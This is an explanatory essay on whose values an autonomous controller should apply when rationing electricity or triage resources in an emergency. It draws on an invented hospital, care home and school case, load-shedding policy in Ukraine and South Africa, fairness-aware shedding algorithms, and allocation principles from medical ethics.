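# Whose values should an autonomous machine follow when it allocates scarce resources in an emergency?

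## The problem and the terms it needs

When a storm, an epidemic or a breakdown leaves a city with too little electricity, too few hospital beds or too few rescue crews, someone has to decide who gets help first. For most of history, people such as army surgeons, triage nurses and control-room engineers made these decisions. Software now does parts of this work. It follows an order of priority that people wrote into it or that it learned from their past decisions. People disagree about what that order should be, with some putting the sickest first and others the young.

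In a hypothetical case that illustrates the disagreement, an automated grid controller has 6 megawatts (MW) to share among three sites that together need 8 MW. The shortage begins on a winter evening and will last four hours. The sites are a hospital, a group of care homes with electric heating, and a school that serves as a heated shelter for children. All figures in the table are invented.

| Site | Power needed | Expected deaths if cut for all four hours | Average years left to the people at risk |
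|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 MW | 3.0 | 15 |
| Care homes | 2 MW | 1.2 | 4 |
| School shelter | 2 MW | 0.4 | 70 |

The death figures already allow for backup generators. An expected 0.4 deaths means an average of four deaths per ten such evenings. The controller has to leave 2 MW of demand unmet. It could do this by switching off the care homes, switching off the school, or running the hospital at half its load.

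### What triage is

Triage, from the French word for sorting, means deciding whom to serve first when there is not enough for everyone in need. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, uses the term broadly to cover attention and rescue as well as medical treatment, and shortages of time and staff as well as equipment. Emergency medicine uses it more strictly. *Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage* gives three conditions that the physician Kenneth Iserson and colleagues require for triage: resources are at least moderately scarce, a health professional examines each patient, and a triage officer ranks the patients by a set system, usually an algorithm or a list of criteria.

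The grid controller meets the conditions on scarcity and method but fails the one on examination, because nobody examines a patient. It has only one estimate per site, so the same 1.2 covers a care-home resident who could sit out a cold evening under blankets and one who could not. Sharing out power is still triage in Longo's sense, but a coarse kind that sorts buildings and accounts for people only through averages.

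The purpose of triage has also changed over time. Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026), in *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, trace it to the battlefield, where preserving the army's manpower came first and the health of the wounded second. A surgeon with those priorities might well treat a man who could fight again next week before one who would survive but couldn't return to fighting. They interviewed 26 German physicians, 14 military and 12 civilian, who mostly justified triage by the number of lives it saves. Both purposes require quickly assessing and ranking casualties, but they can lead to different rankings of the same people.

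### Questions of fact and questions of value

One of the military physicians in those interviews said that properly done triage depends only on who has the better chance of survival. Estimating that chance is a medical question, but choosing to consider nothing else is a moral decision, one so familiar in medicine that people can mistake it for part of the science. Longo argues that triage is never merely technical, because it distributes chances of survival and every triage system embeds assumptions about which signs indicate urgency and which risks are acceptable.

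In the invented case, the factual questions are how many people would die at each site, how long the generators would run and how fast the rooms would cool. Engineers and doctors can study these questions, but they can get the answers wrong. Measurement at a distance is still rough. Longo cites work by Mösch and colleagues on reading heart rates from a drone, in which the overall error was 14.3 beats a minute and a third of the recordings gave no usable result.

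Better instruments would shrink such errors, but they would not settle whether the controller should cut the care homes or the school. Cutting the care homes would cause three times as many deaths as cutting the school, 1.2 against 0.4. But far fewer years of life would be lost, because 1.2 deaths at 4 years each come to 4.8 years, while 0.4 deaths at 70 years each come to 28. Two engineers who accept all these figures can give opposite orders without either being wrong about the facts.

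Values enter the decision in three places: what counts as harm, how to weigh harms to different people, and who counts at all.

Harm could mean deaths or years of life lost, or it could also include frostbite, fear and postponed operations. Defining it also requires deciding whether two risks with the same expected number of deaths are equally bad, which statistics cannot settle. An expected 0.4 deaths at the school, for example, might mean a 40 per cent chance that one child dies or a 4 per cent chance that ten die together.

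Even someone who counts only deaths has to decide whether a child's death weighs the same as a ninety-year-old's. Treating the two as equal is also a decision, because it sets their relative weight to one, and the controller cannot run with the weight unset. Considerations other than age need weights too. Moskop and Iserson (2007), in a review of the moral foundations of triage, observe that triage systems tend to promote human life, health, efficient use of resources and fairness, and tend to disregard autonomy, fidelity and the ownership of resources. On the grid, a care-home manager's promise to residents' families involves fidelity, and a hospital's contract for uninterrupted supply comes close to ownership. A controller that followed the usual triage pattern would give both a weight of zero, which may well be right but is still a choice that somebody has to make.

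The question of who counts is the easiest to overlook. The table has three rows, and none covers a man at home on an electric breathing machine or the patients who will need the hospital tomorrow. They can be left out without anyone deciding against them, simply because nobody listed them. Longo sees a similar danger in disaster drones. As automatic sensing spreads, people may gradually come to be treated as eligible for rescue only if the system can detect them. Skin tone affected the drone's heart-rate readings, as did movement, blood and dirt, so a measurement fault can become a moral problem by affecting who gets noticed.

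### Machine ethics, autonomy and the rule set

Machine ethics studies which moral considerations machines should act on and how to make them do so. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics* (2019), distinguish it from the larger field of AI ethics or robot ethics, which studies how the people who design, make and operate the machines should behave. Both fields apply to the grid controller, because its behaviour results from choices its makers made earlier.

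Here, a machine is autonomous if it makes decisions without a person approving each one. It need not be conscious or have free will. People may still write its rules, watch it run and step in when something looks wrong. Winfield and colleagues call this "supervised autonomy", because the system, rather than the supervisor, makes the low-level decisions. The grid controller is autonomous in this sense if it opens the switch to the school by itself, even with an engineer at the screen.

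If the engineer had to confirm each cut, the machine would formally no longer be autonomous. Longo notes that the European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for emergency patient triage and safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, and provides for human oversight of them. But oversight requires more than a person's presence, and Longo, drawing on Sterz and colleagues, lists among its conditions the power to change the outcome and access to the information needed to judge it. People who lack these tend to approve the output without scrutiny and then take the blame for it. An engineer with thirty seconds and one recommended cut is in practice applying the machine's priorities.

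The machine's rule set consists of those priorities and the weights and prohibitions it applies when it allocates. Rule sets can take very different forms, which can be sorted using the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents that James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, draws in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). A machine is an implicit ethical agent when its designers have built ethical considerations, typically about safety or security, into the way it works. Moor's examples include a cash machine that checks the account and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations. It adjusts general principles to the case and can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict.

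An implicit version of the grid controller might hold a fixed list: cut power to the school before the care homes, and never cut it to the hospital. Whoever wrote the list presumably had reasons, but the machine does not contain them. An explicit version would contain an estimate of the harm at each site, a weight for each kind of harm and a procedure for comparing the totals. The two might issue the same orders on most evenings, but they differ when circumstances change. Suppose the list puts schools first because they are empty at night. On an evening when the school is full of children, the implicit controller still cuts its power. Moor describes a program with the same weakness, which he calls the Goodman agent. It stores years as two digits, works harmlessly until 2000 and then goes wrong, although the program has not changed.

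The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree, and Winfield and colleagues report that it remains controversial. A list with many exceptions, for example, starts to resemble a set of principles. The distinction matters less for the question of whose values govern the machine, since both designs contain somebody's ranking. Winfield and colleagues also trace a robot's ethics to its designers, who have intentions while robots do not, and they describe an ethical robot as embodying its designers' good intentions. The distinction matters more to anyone who wants to challenge the ranking, because an outsider can object to a stated weight, whereas a bare list shows only who loses power and leaves the outsider to guess why.

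### What changes when a machine decides

People can perform triage without making all their reasoning explicit. An engineer may spare the school because cutting it feels wrong, without ever putting a number on a child's life. The physicians interviewed by Seelig and colleagues described triage in war and after mass-casualty incidents as based on algorithms, but they reported no algorithm or national standard for the pandemic. These interviews cannot be generalized to German medicine as a whole, but they show that doctors can face triage without an agreed rule. A machine, however, needs some rule before it can produce any allocation.

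So the judgement has to become a rule. Either someone writes the rule down, or the machine learns it from records of earlier decisions and follows it even though nobody has stated it. If engineers usually cut off care homes before schools, a system that learns from their logs will probably do the same, which would make a preference for the young into policy without any official having approved it.

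The rule also has to exist before the emergency. Longo describes the Aerial Remote Triage System, a drone protocol that ranks casualties by major bleeding, ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life. It has a separate "violet" category for people whom no one could ethically declare dead from a distance. He points out that these judgements about who comes first are in place before any human supervisor acts. Settling them early helps because the people writing the rule have time to argue and do not yet know whose relatives will need help, but they have to guess what the emergency will look like.

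Finally, the rule applies to everyone. If a rule set installed in every control room undervalues old people, it does so on every cold night. One engineer with the same bias affects only the decisions made on her shift, and a colleague may err in the other direction.

Paper protocols share most of these features, and the doctors' mass-casualty algorithms show that explicit triage rules do not require computers. An autonomous machine removes the person who can depart from the protocol when its result looks absurd. Moor thinks using one could still be worthwhile. He calls the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina dangerously incompetent, and argues that machines able to track large amounts of information might one day make triage decisions more competently and fairly. Longo cites experimental evidence that suggests a narrower role for machines. In work by Van den Bosch and colleagues,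 systems that gave advice or took on delegated tasks seemed to preserve ethical compliance better than systems that did the triage alone.

Moor also distinguishes being competent to make a decision from being the right one to make it. A robot might choose a woman's next meal very well, and she would still be justified in wanting to choose it herself. Likewise, a grid controller that forecast deaths perfectly would be able to answer the factual questions, but that skill would not give it the authority to rank the people who might die.

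### How the case differs from the trolley problem

The case resembles the trolley problem, which grew out of an example that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about self-driving cars, used dilemmas of this type. Power shortages differ in several ways. The driver must choose one track, but the controller can divide the electricity, for example by running the hospital at half load or alternating the cut between the care homes and the school. The people on the tram's track are certain to die, while the table gives only averages, and only for a cut of the full four hours. One hour without heating might cause far fewer than a quarter as many deaths. A real grid also has far more than three sites. The controller therefore needs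 a rule that covers every way of dividing the power among all the sites, based on estimates of harm that may be wrong.

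## How power is shared between public sites in a shortage

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and if demand stays too high, the whole system can collapse. Load shedding prevents this by cutting some users off so that the rest of the grid keeps running. In *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* (2023), Eskom, South Africa's state-owned electricity company, told the North Gauteng High Court that recovery from a national blackout could take days or even weeks, and that water supply, sewage treatment, telephones, payments and fuel distribution would shut down in the meantime. Even a hospital that is exempt from planned cuts therefore depends on other users being cut off.

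### Who sets the amount and who chooses the sites

In Australia, different bodies decide how much power to cut and where to cut it. *Load shedding*, a factsheet from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), describes the sequence. When a shortage threatens, AEMO first imports more power from other states, calls on users who can reduce their demand, and draws on emergency reserves. If these measures are not enough, AEMO decides how much consumption to cut. Network companies and the state or territory government then decide which areas lose power, following a plan that each government has drawn up with the industry. They rotate the cuts wherever possible.

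Victoria differs slightly because AEMO also plans the transmission system there, so it helps the state government set the order of priority. According to the factsheet, AEMO and the industry try to limit the effect on major health facilities, emergency services and public transport, but all consumers should prepare for outages.

Australia splits the job roughly into questions of fact and questions of value. Working out how many megawatts the grid lacks is mostly engineering, although the answer also depends on how much risk of collapse people will accept. The choice of which district loses power first is mostly about priorities. In the invented case, somebody has already established that 2 MW must be cut, and the controller chooses where to cut it, a decision that Australian states and network companies keep for themselves.

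Whoever chooses the sites is limited to the switches that exist. Distribution companies generally disconnect a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to a whole neighbourhood, rather than single buildings. A hospital with its own feeder can keep power while the streets around it lose it, but a hospital that shares a feeder keeps power only if its neighbours do. The North Gauteng High Court called this problem "embeddedness". Sparing an embedded hospital can mean sparing a suburb or even a town, in which case the operator has shed no load.

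Wiring laid years earlier can limit the controller's options, whatever values it follows. If the care homes and the school in the invented case shared one feeder, the controller could not choose between the old and the young. It could either disconnect both, which would cause 1.6 expected deaths and leave 2 MW unused, or disconnect the hospital, which would cause 3.0.

### Ukraine's changing lists

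Many grids have a list of protected sites that official rules exempt from planned power cuts. Ukraine has revised its lists repeatedly since late 2025, after Russian attacks damaged its power stations and networks. Everyone else in Ukraine loses power in turn, on an hourly schedule.

In early December 2025 the cabinet gave the regional military administrations, which govern the regions in wartime, two days to update their lists. Censor.NET's *Cabinet of Ministers adopts series of decisions to improve electricity supply* reported that hospitals, schools, vital public services and defence manufacturers kept their full supply. The administrations had to remove from the lists any consumer that was not critically important under current conditions, and the power this freed would go to households. The cabinet also told public bodies to save power on decorative lighting but keep street lights on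 along roads with many accidents.

By 8 January 2026 the revision had released 911 MW, according to a statement by Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko in UNN's *Additional 911 MW of capacity released into the general grid*. This was demand from sites that had lost their exemption and joined the ordinary outage schedules, not new generation. Svyrydenko credited the change with steadying the schedules during a week of sharp cold. Her claim is plausible, but it comes from the government that made the decision, and UNN's article offers no independent check.

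Later in January the government added to the lists. Bereziuk, in *Homes with electric heating will not be disconnected from the power supply*, reported that apartment buildings with electric heating now counted as critical infrastructure. They would be exempt from scheduled outages but not from emergency shutdowns, which disconnect even critical sites. Households in these buildings lose their heat along with their lights, so an outage harms them more than it harms neighbours with gas boilers. Until then the lists had mostly sorted sites by purpose, but this addition was based on how an outage would affect the people inside.

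In February the government trimmed the lists again. RBC-Ukraine reported that Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal called hospitals, water utilities and social facilities an unconditional priority and said that other institutions would gradually move to generators. Delo.ua's *В Україні оновлять списки критично важливих підприємств, яким не вимикатимуть світло* reports that on 6 August 2026 the cabinet split each list into a winter list, which runs from 1 October to 31 March, and a summer list for the other six months. The regions and the city of Kyiv had until 28 August to approve them. Shmyhal expected the change to leave more electricity for households and to spread it more evenly between regions.

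Ukrainian officials changed the order of priority at least four times in nine months. Rules installed in a controller in November 2025 and never updated would have been out of date within weeks. Each protected site also lengthens the outages for everyone else, which a priority list does not show, and the government acted when it judged that households were going without power for too long.

Another weakness of a list is that it may not help when the protected sites together need more power than the grid can supply. In Ukraine, all three sites in the invented case could plausibly qualify, the hospital and the school by name and the care homes as a social facility. Together they need 8 MW, but the controller has only 6 MW, and the list gives no basis for prioritizing one site over another.

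### South Africa's court orders

In 2023, nineteen applicants in South Africa, including opposition parties, trade unions and two senior hospital doctors, sued Eskom and the government over load shedding. Eskom was cutting power to areas in rotation because demand exceeded supply by 4,000 to 6,000 MW at almost any given time. The applicants asked the North Gauteng High Court to exempt public health facilities, public schools and police stations from the cuts, not to end them altogether. They had at first also sought exemptions for telephone networks, water suppliers and small businesses selling perishable food, but later dropped these.

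South Africa's constitution does not mention a right to electricity, so the applicants relied on rights that people cannot exercise without it: life, security of the person, basic education and access to health care. The doctors described newborn units, operating theatres and life-support machines that need constant power. Many rural and township schools have no backup supply and close for the day when the power goes out, so their pupils miss lessons and often the only meal they can count on. Eskom conceded that load shedding causes human suffering and harms the rights in question.

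On 5 May 2023 three judges ordered the Minister of Public Enterprises to take "all reasonable steps" within 60 days to prevent load shedding from interrupting the supply to these three kinds of site. They left the method to him, so he could secure an exemption for a site if its feeder could be isolated, or provide a generator or another source if it could not. The government replied that every public hospital already had generators. The judges found this inadequate because the generators often could not run all the equipment and ran out of diesel, and hospitals were paying for fuel with money meant for salaries and medicines.

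André de Ruyter, until recently Eskom's chief executive, had warned that wide exemptions would force the company to halt essential maintenance, TechCentral reported. According to Daily Investor, he also saw a serious risk of a national blackout. The size of the claim explains some of his concern. Business Report's *Gauteng High Court orders the government to exempt key institutions* put it at 93 hospitals, 85 police stations and 23,000 schools. An operator might find separate feeders for 93 hospitals, but thousands of schools sit in ordinary neighbourhoods, and exempting all their feeders would probably exempt much of the country. His warning applies much less to powering these sites with generators, which take nothing from the grid.

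The May order never took full effect. The government's application for leave to appeal suspended it, and in September the applicants withdrew the second half of their case, which BusinessLIVE explains the interim order depended on. On 1 December, in a parallel case brought by the Democratic Alliance, another opposition party, the same judges made almost the same order against the newly appointed Minister of Electricity, with a deadline of 31 January 2024. In the North Gauteng High Court's second judgment in *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* (2023), they also declared that the energy crisis breached seven constitutional rights. They refused to appoint an outside supervisor for the government's energy plan because they thought this would intrude on the executive's work.

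The minister's evidence in that judgment shows how slow exemptions are. The health department had identified 213 hospitals for exclusion from load shedding. It had excluded 76 and was working on another 46. Solar panels and batteries for the 137 hospitals still waiting would cost R10.1 billion. That is about three times the annual cost of running generators, which the minister put at R3.3 billion, mostly for diesel. The judges pointed out that the department had already reported the 213 and 76 in March, and that the minister had offered nothing for schools or police stations.

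Eskom objected to a declaration naming it among those at fault for the energy crisis, which it blamed on governments that had not authorised enough new power stations and a regulator that had kept tariffs too low. It also argued, according to The Citizen's *Load shedding case*, that the order would severely restrict its control of load shedding. The judges rejected this second argument on 16 May 2024, when they refused leave to appeal. According to The Citizen's report of the ruling, they said that the order bound only the minister and that he could not compel Eskom to do anything unlawful.

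Eskom then went to the Supreme Court of Appeal, Business Day (2024) reported in June. The court refused the government permission to appeal but granted it to Eskom, according to *ActionSA Will Fight Any Eskom Litigation That Overturns Landmark Loadshedding Judgement*, an October 2024 statement by Beaumont, one of the parties. No judgment on the appeal appears to have followed. The question has also become less pressing, since by November 2025 TechCentral was reporting that load shedding had virtually vanished. Courts still intervene in other kinds of power cut. Ellis (2026) reported in June, in *Makhanda high court halts drastic Eskom power cuts for troubled Karoo municipality*, that the court had temporarily halted cuts of up to 14 hours a day, which Eskom had threatened over a municipality's unpaid debts.

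### The choice as an optimisation problem

The South African judges never had to say whether a hospital should come before a school, because they ordered power for both. A controller with 6 MW and 8 MW of demand needs a way to compare them. Engineers usually write such a choice as an optimisation problem, in which the machine searches for the allocation with the lowest total harm that the supply allows:

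minimise Σ wᵢ hᵢ (1 − xᵢ), subject to Σ dᵢ xᵢ ≤ S

Here *i* runs over the sites. The machine sets xᵢ to 1 if it powers site *i* and to 0 if it doesn't. Site *i* has demand dᵢ, the expected harm of cutting its power is hᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight of that harm. The available supply is S. Engineers can estimate d, h and S. The weights come from the rule set, and who has the authority to set them is a separate question.

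Only three allocations in the invented case need comparing, because any other that fits within 6 MW leaves more people without power for no gain. The table uses an age weight, *w*, so that a child's life counts *w* times as much as that of a care-home resident or hospital patient.

| Sites powered | Power used | Expected deaths | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and care homes | 6 MW | 0.4 | 0.4 × *w* |
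| Hospital and school | 6 MW | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Care homes and school | 4 MW | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If all lives count equally, *w* is 1 and the machine powers the hospital and the care homes. It powers the school instead only if 0.4 × *w* exceeds 1.2, that is, if *w* is above 3. The machine therefore makes the same choice whether a child's life counts the same as a resident's or twice as much. Setting *w* by remaining life-years would put it well above 3, so the machine would power the school.

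No age weight, however large, would make the machine cut power to the whole hospital, because cutting the care homes already frees enough power with fewer expected deaths. Running the hospital at half load also frees 2 MW. If the harm fell in proportion, this would cause 1.5 expected deaths, more than cutting either of the other sites would. The number would be lower if the hospital could cut power to its laundry and offices first.

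The break-even weight is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If the true figure for the school were 0.6 deaths instead of 0.4, the weight would fall to 2, and if it were 0.2, the weight would rise to 6. Two people who value a child's life equally may therefore still disagree about whether the controller should spare the school, because they have different estimates of how fast a school hall cools down.

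In the same formula, a protected-site list fixes x at 1 for certain sites. The South African order names public schools and health establishments but not care homes. With no spare generator, a controller that followed the order literally would power the hospital and the school, leaving 1.2 expected deaths at the care homes. A machine with an age weight above 3 would make the same allocation, although the judges never considered such a weight and wanted to protect lessons and school meals.

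### Sharing the cut over time

So far each site has been either on or off for the whole evening. Alternating the cut between sites changes the answer if the first hour without power does less harm than later ones. Suppose harm grows with the square of the hours without power. A site cut for one hour out of four then suffers (1/4)², or one sixteenth, of the deaths in the first section's table, and a site cut for three hours suffers nine sixteenths.

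The controller keeps the hospital's power on and cuts power to the care homes for one hour and to the school for the other three. The expected deaths are 1.2 × 1/16 = 0.075 at the care homes and 0.4 × 9/16 = 0.225 at the school. The total is 0.3, compared with 0.4 if the school had no power all evening. With equal weights, no other split between these two sites gives a lower total, because at this split another minute without power would do the same harm at either one.

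Rotation also makes the effect of the age weight more gradual. With whole-evening cuts, *w* has no effect on the machine's decision until it reaches 3, when the decision reverses. With rotation, the best outage length for the care homes is 4*w* / (3 + *w*) hours, which increases with *w*.

| Age weight | Care homes off | School off | Expected deaths at care homes | Expected deaths at school | Total |
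|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 3 hours | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 3 hours | 1 hour | 0.675 | 0.025 | 0.7 |

So people who disagree about the weight would be arguing over an hour or so of heating rather than which building goes without heating all evening. Each of them would still care about the result, because raising the weight from 1 to 9 more than doubles the number of deaths.

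Under the square rule, if the controller may include the hospital in the rotation, its best plan cuts power to the hospital for about 22 minutes, the care homes for 55 minutes and the school for 2 hours 44 minutes. Expected deaths fall from 0.3 to 0.27, so protecting the hospital would add 0.03 expected deaths. Most hospital managers would reject this calculation, and they would probably be right, because harm comes early at a hospital, where a patient in the middle of an operation may not survive the first five minutes without power.

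If harm grew in proportion to time, the plan of one hour and three hours would cause 0.6 expected deaths, which is worse than cutting the school throughout. The case for rotation therefore depends on how buildings and people's bodies respond to longer outages, which someone has to measure. Separately, people may favor rotation as a fair way to share a burden, even when it saves nobody.

### Algorithms that spread the cuts

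Researchers have begun to write fairness into load-shedding software, partly because the most efficient cuts tend to fall on the same places. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024) point out in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* that a program which minimises power losses will tend to cut off remote areas, because supplying them over long lines wastes more electricity. They used a standard test network of 14 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet. They doubled demand to 518 MW and removed the largest generator, which left 440 MW of capacity, at least 78 MW short of demand.

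Their program first looked for the cheapest solution, which put most of the cuts on three buses. One small bus among them lost almost all its power. They then added a limit on inequality based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. They calculated what share of its demand each bus lost and compared these shares across every pair of buses. The coefficient is zero if all buses lose the same share and approaches one as the cuts concentrate on a few. Limiting the coefficient to 0.05 spread the cuts across the network, but total cost rose by 1.27 per cent and the program shed another 1.03 MW.

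*Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), a review of this kind of research, uses the term "price of fairness" for the efficiency a network gives up to treat its users more equally. In Fang and colleagues' test this loss was small, but they measured it in dollars and megawatts, and counted a megawatt lost the same at every bus.

In the invented case, an equal spread would take a quarter of the power from each site. If harm grew in proportion to the power lost, this would cause 1.15 expected deaths, nearly three times as many as cutting the school alone. If harm grew with the square of the share lost, the same cut would cause about 0.29. An even spread might therefore be close to the best plan or a very bad one, and an operator cannot tell which from a Gini coefficient of megawatts.

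In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) aim to make such calculations fast enough for an emergency, when operators may have only milliseconds to seconds to act. Their program minimises the load shed and, as a lesser aim, the cost of generation. Under its fairness limits, no area may lose a share of its power far above the average, no two areas' shares may differ by more than a set amount, and the cuts may not fall too heavily on areas with certain social features.

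The full problem is slow to solve because it contains many limits and the computer must find which ones bind, meaning which ones the best solution reaches exactly. Only some bind on any given evening. Once these are identified, the computer can drop the rest and solve a simple set of linear equations. Zhou and colleagues therefore solved the full problem many times in advance and trained a neural network to predict the binding limits from the pattern of demand.

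They checked the algebra on a toy grid with three buses, then used a synthetic grid of 73 buses and 120 lines modelled on the region between Los Angeles and Las Vegas. They generated 2,500 demand patterns. For the limits that bind only some of the time, the predictions were right 99.46 per cent of the time. On an ordinary laptop, the full problem took a median of 6.13 seconds to solve and the linear equations 0.3 milliseconds, about 20,000 times faster.

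The speed is impressive, but the test was narrow. Zhou and colleagues varied the demand at only two of the 73 buses, which produced just seven patterns of binding limits. The 0.3 milliseconds covers only solving the equations once the binding limits are known. A real emergency might involve a broken line or a combination of demands absent from the neural network's training data, and a wrong prediction could then produce a plan that violates one of the limits.

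The social features matter more than the speed to the question of whose values the machine follows. The five tested were disability, language, minority status, transportation and housing type. For each feature, the program multiplies each area's score by the share of power that area loses, adds up the results and keeps the total below a ceiling. Because neither the scores nor the cuts can be negative, a low ceiling steers cuts away from areas with high scores. This differs from the aim Zhou and colleagues describe, which is to make the cuts independent of each feature.

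Age is one of their examples of features a designer might include, though it is not among the five they tested. A column with the share of residents over 75 would protect the old, and one with the share under 18 the young. An engineer preparing the data could therefore decide which group to protect by choosing a column heading, and people reading the formula would not see that choice.

Other work compares households instead of areas. Oluwasuji and colleagues studied how often each home loses power during load shedding in developing countries, and how much comfort its supply provides. *Fairly Wired* (2025) continues this research with a rule called leximin, which makes the worst-off user as well off as possible, then does the same for the second worst-off, and so on. The result depends heavily on what "well off" means. If it means hours of supply, a family with a dialysis machine has the same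 claim to power as a family with a large television.

These measures capture how evenly megawatts, outages or comfort are spread across areas or homes. They don't count deaths or consider how much an hour without power would hurt the people there. Zhou and colleagues let an operator set a lower maximum cut for critical loads, so a list of protected sites could be added to their program that way. Somebody would first have to decide which sites count as critical, and the program would then share out what is left.

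Sharing power more fairly does not always mean supplying less of it. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) compares two methods of scheduling network repairs after outages, one that considers equity and one based on distance. Over a simulated 30 days, the share of demand left unserved ended at about 2 per cent with the equity-based method and about 12 per cent with the other. The equity-based method also balanced the workload better between parts of the network, which may explain much of the gain. Such gains are likely to be smaller when a grid is short of generation, because better scheduling cannot increase the amount of power available.

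Fang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and the restoration study all report simulations. It is unclear whether any utility has used a fairness-aware shedding algorithm in live operation. In Ukraine and South Africa, ministers, regional officials and judges decided the priorities and set them out in lists.

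## Principles for deciding who is served first

Anyone who writes a priority list or sets an age weight needs a reason for putting one site ahead of another. Most of the developed arguments about such reasons come from medicine, where doctors have to ration organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sort eight principles into four categories:

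| Aim | Principles |
|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery; first come, first served |
| Favouring the worst off | Sickest first; youngest first |
| Maximising total benefit | Most lives; most life-years |
| Promoting or rewarding usefulness | Priority to people who can save others (instrumental value); priority for past service or sacrifice (reciprocity) |

"Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions" (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) distinguishes insufficient principles from flawed ones. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters, but can still be part of a mixed system. A flawed principle brings in something that should not matter, such as wealth, and makes any system that includes it flawed too. The paper finds all eight principles it considers insufficient on their own, and rejects first come, first served and sickest first as flawed.

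### Equal chances

A lottery gives every claimant the same chance, whatever their age, health or usefulness. The main argument for it is that each person's wish to go on living deserves equal respect, and people can share an indivisible resource equally only by having equal chances of getting it. A lottery is also quick and hard to rig. But it would be just as likely to save someone who stands to gain four months of life as someone who stands to gain 40 years, and Persad and colleagues think no one should leave such a choice to luck.

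First come, first served means helping people in the order they ask. In intensive care, doctors following this rule don't have to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to a later arrival. But people with money, information and free time tend to arrive earlier, so the rule favours them. On an electricity grid there is hardly a queue, because most sites are already drawing power when the shortage begins. The rule would favour whoever connected first, and a shelter that opened that evening would come last.

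### The most lives

Under this principle, the right allocation is the one that leaves the fewest people dead. It seems easy to defend, since every life is valuable and nobody has to compare one life with another. The philosopher John Taurek rejected it in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), where he imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to decide who gets the drug, and he would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

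Taurek first supposes that he knows and likes David, and thinks he could then give David the whole drug without doing wrong. Since liking David could not cancel a real duty to save the five others, he doubts that such a duty exists. Next he supposes that the drug belongs to David, who could keep it without wronging the five. Taurek infers that another owner may also choose to save David, so there can be no general duty to save the five. He also argues that the five deaths would be worse for the five, while David's death would be worse for David, and he cannot make good sense of an outcome that is worse without being worse for anyone in particular. Finally, he denies that losses to different people add up. Many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone, and none of the five would lose more by dying than David would.

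In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answers that David may save his own life rather than the five because it is his own. A stranger who holds the drug gives up nothing by saving the five, so David's excuse does not apply to him. Parfit also argues that losses can be added up. One person suffers more from fifty headaches than from one, and he sees no reason why the sum should stop making sense when the headaches belong to fifty people. Taurek thinks that a coin toss best expresses equal concern for everyone, but Parfit holds that saving the larger group also expresses it, because each person counts for one and so more people count for more.

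Parfit shows that the sum makes sense, but someone could accept this and still deny that a larger sum matters more. *Save the Five*, a more recent reply to Taurek, argues against that denial from the weaker premise that we should improve one person's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else. Suppose a die roll has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a bigger one, and nobody knows who is where. Considered alone, each person has a five-in-six chance of survival if the rescue ship goes to the bigger island and a one-in-six chance if it goes to the smaller one. Choosing the better chance for all six means sending the ship to the bigger island, which saves five.

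This works best when nobody knows who will be in which group. Officials who write a controller's rules in advance are partly in that position. Taurek himself accepted that people who jointly own an evacuation ship could agree beforehand to save the greater number, because this gives each of them the best chance. A public grid is more like that ship than like a privately owned drug.

He also described an exception for cases where most of the islanders live in the north, since the southerners then know that the ship will always go north and have little reason to call the policy equal. Parents at a small school could make the same complaint about a controller that always saves the most lives. Their complaint is weaker if the same families will also need hospitals and care homes over the years, but some families will need them much less than others.

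Counting lives also leaves out how much life each person would lose. Persad and colleagues compare saving one 20-year-old who could live another 60 years with saving three 70-year-olds who could live another ten each. They think the right choice is unclear, but a rule that counts only lives would save the three.

### The most life-years

A rule that maximises life-years would save the 20-year-old, because 60 years is more than the 30 that the other three have between them. If living longer is good for a person, saving more years seems better than saving fewer. But the total does not show who gets the years, so an extra year counts the same for someone who has already lived eighty years as for someone who has lived twenty. The rule can also sacrifice many people for one. With the figures in the invented case, it would save one child with 70 years left over 17 care-home residents with 68 years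 left between them.

### Priority to the worst off

This principle gives priority to whoever would be worst off without help. People apply it in different ways, because "worst off" can describe someone's condition now or their life as a whole.

The sickest-first principle gives priority to whoever is worst off now. Emergency departments use it, and it fits the common feeling that we must rescue people in immediate danger. Healthier patients may also be able to recover without help or get it later. Persad and colleagues object that a liver may go to someone who is acutely ill while a patient with slower liver disease deteriorates and ends up worse off. The principle also doesn't account for how much good the treatment would do.

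They concede that it makes more sense when scarcity is temporary. A four-hour power shortage is temporary, and a controller that can rotate the cuts may be able to heat one building now and another later. So the objection is weaker for electricity than for livers, as long as the later help arrives in time.

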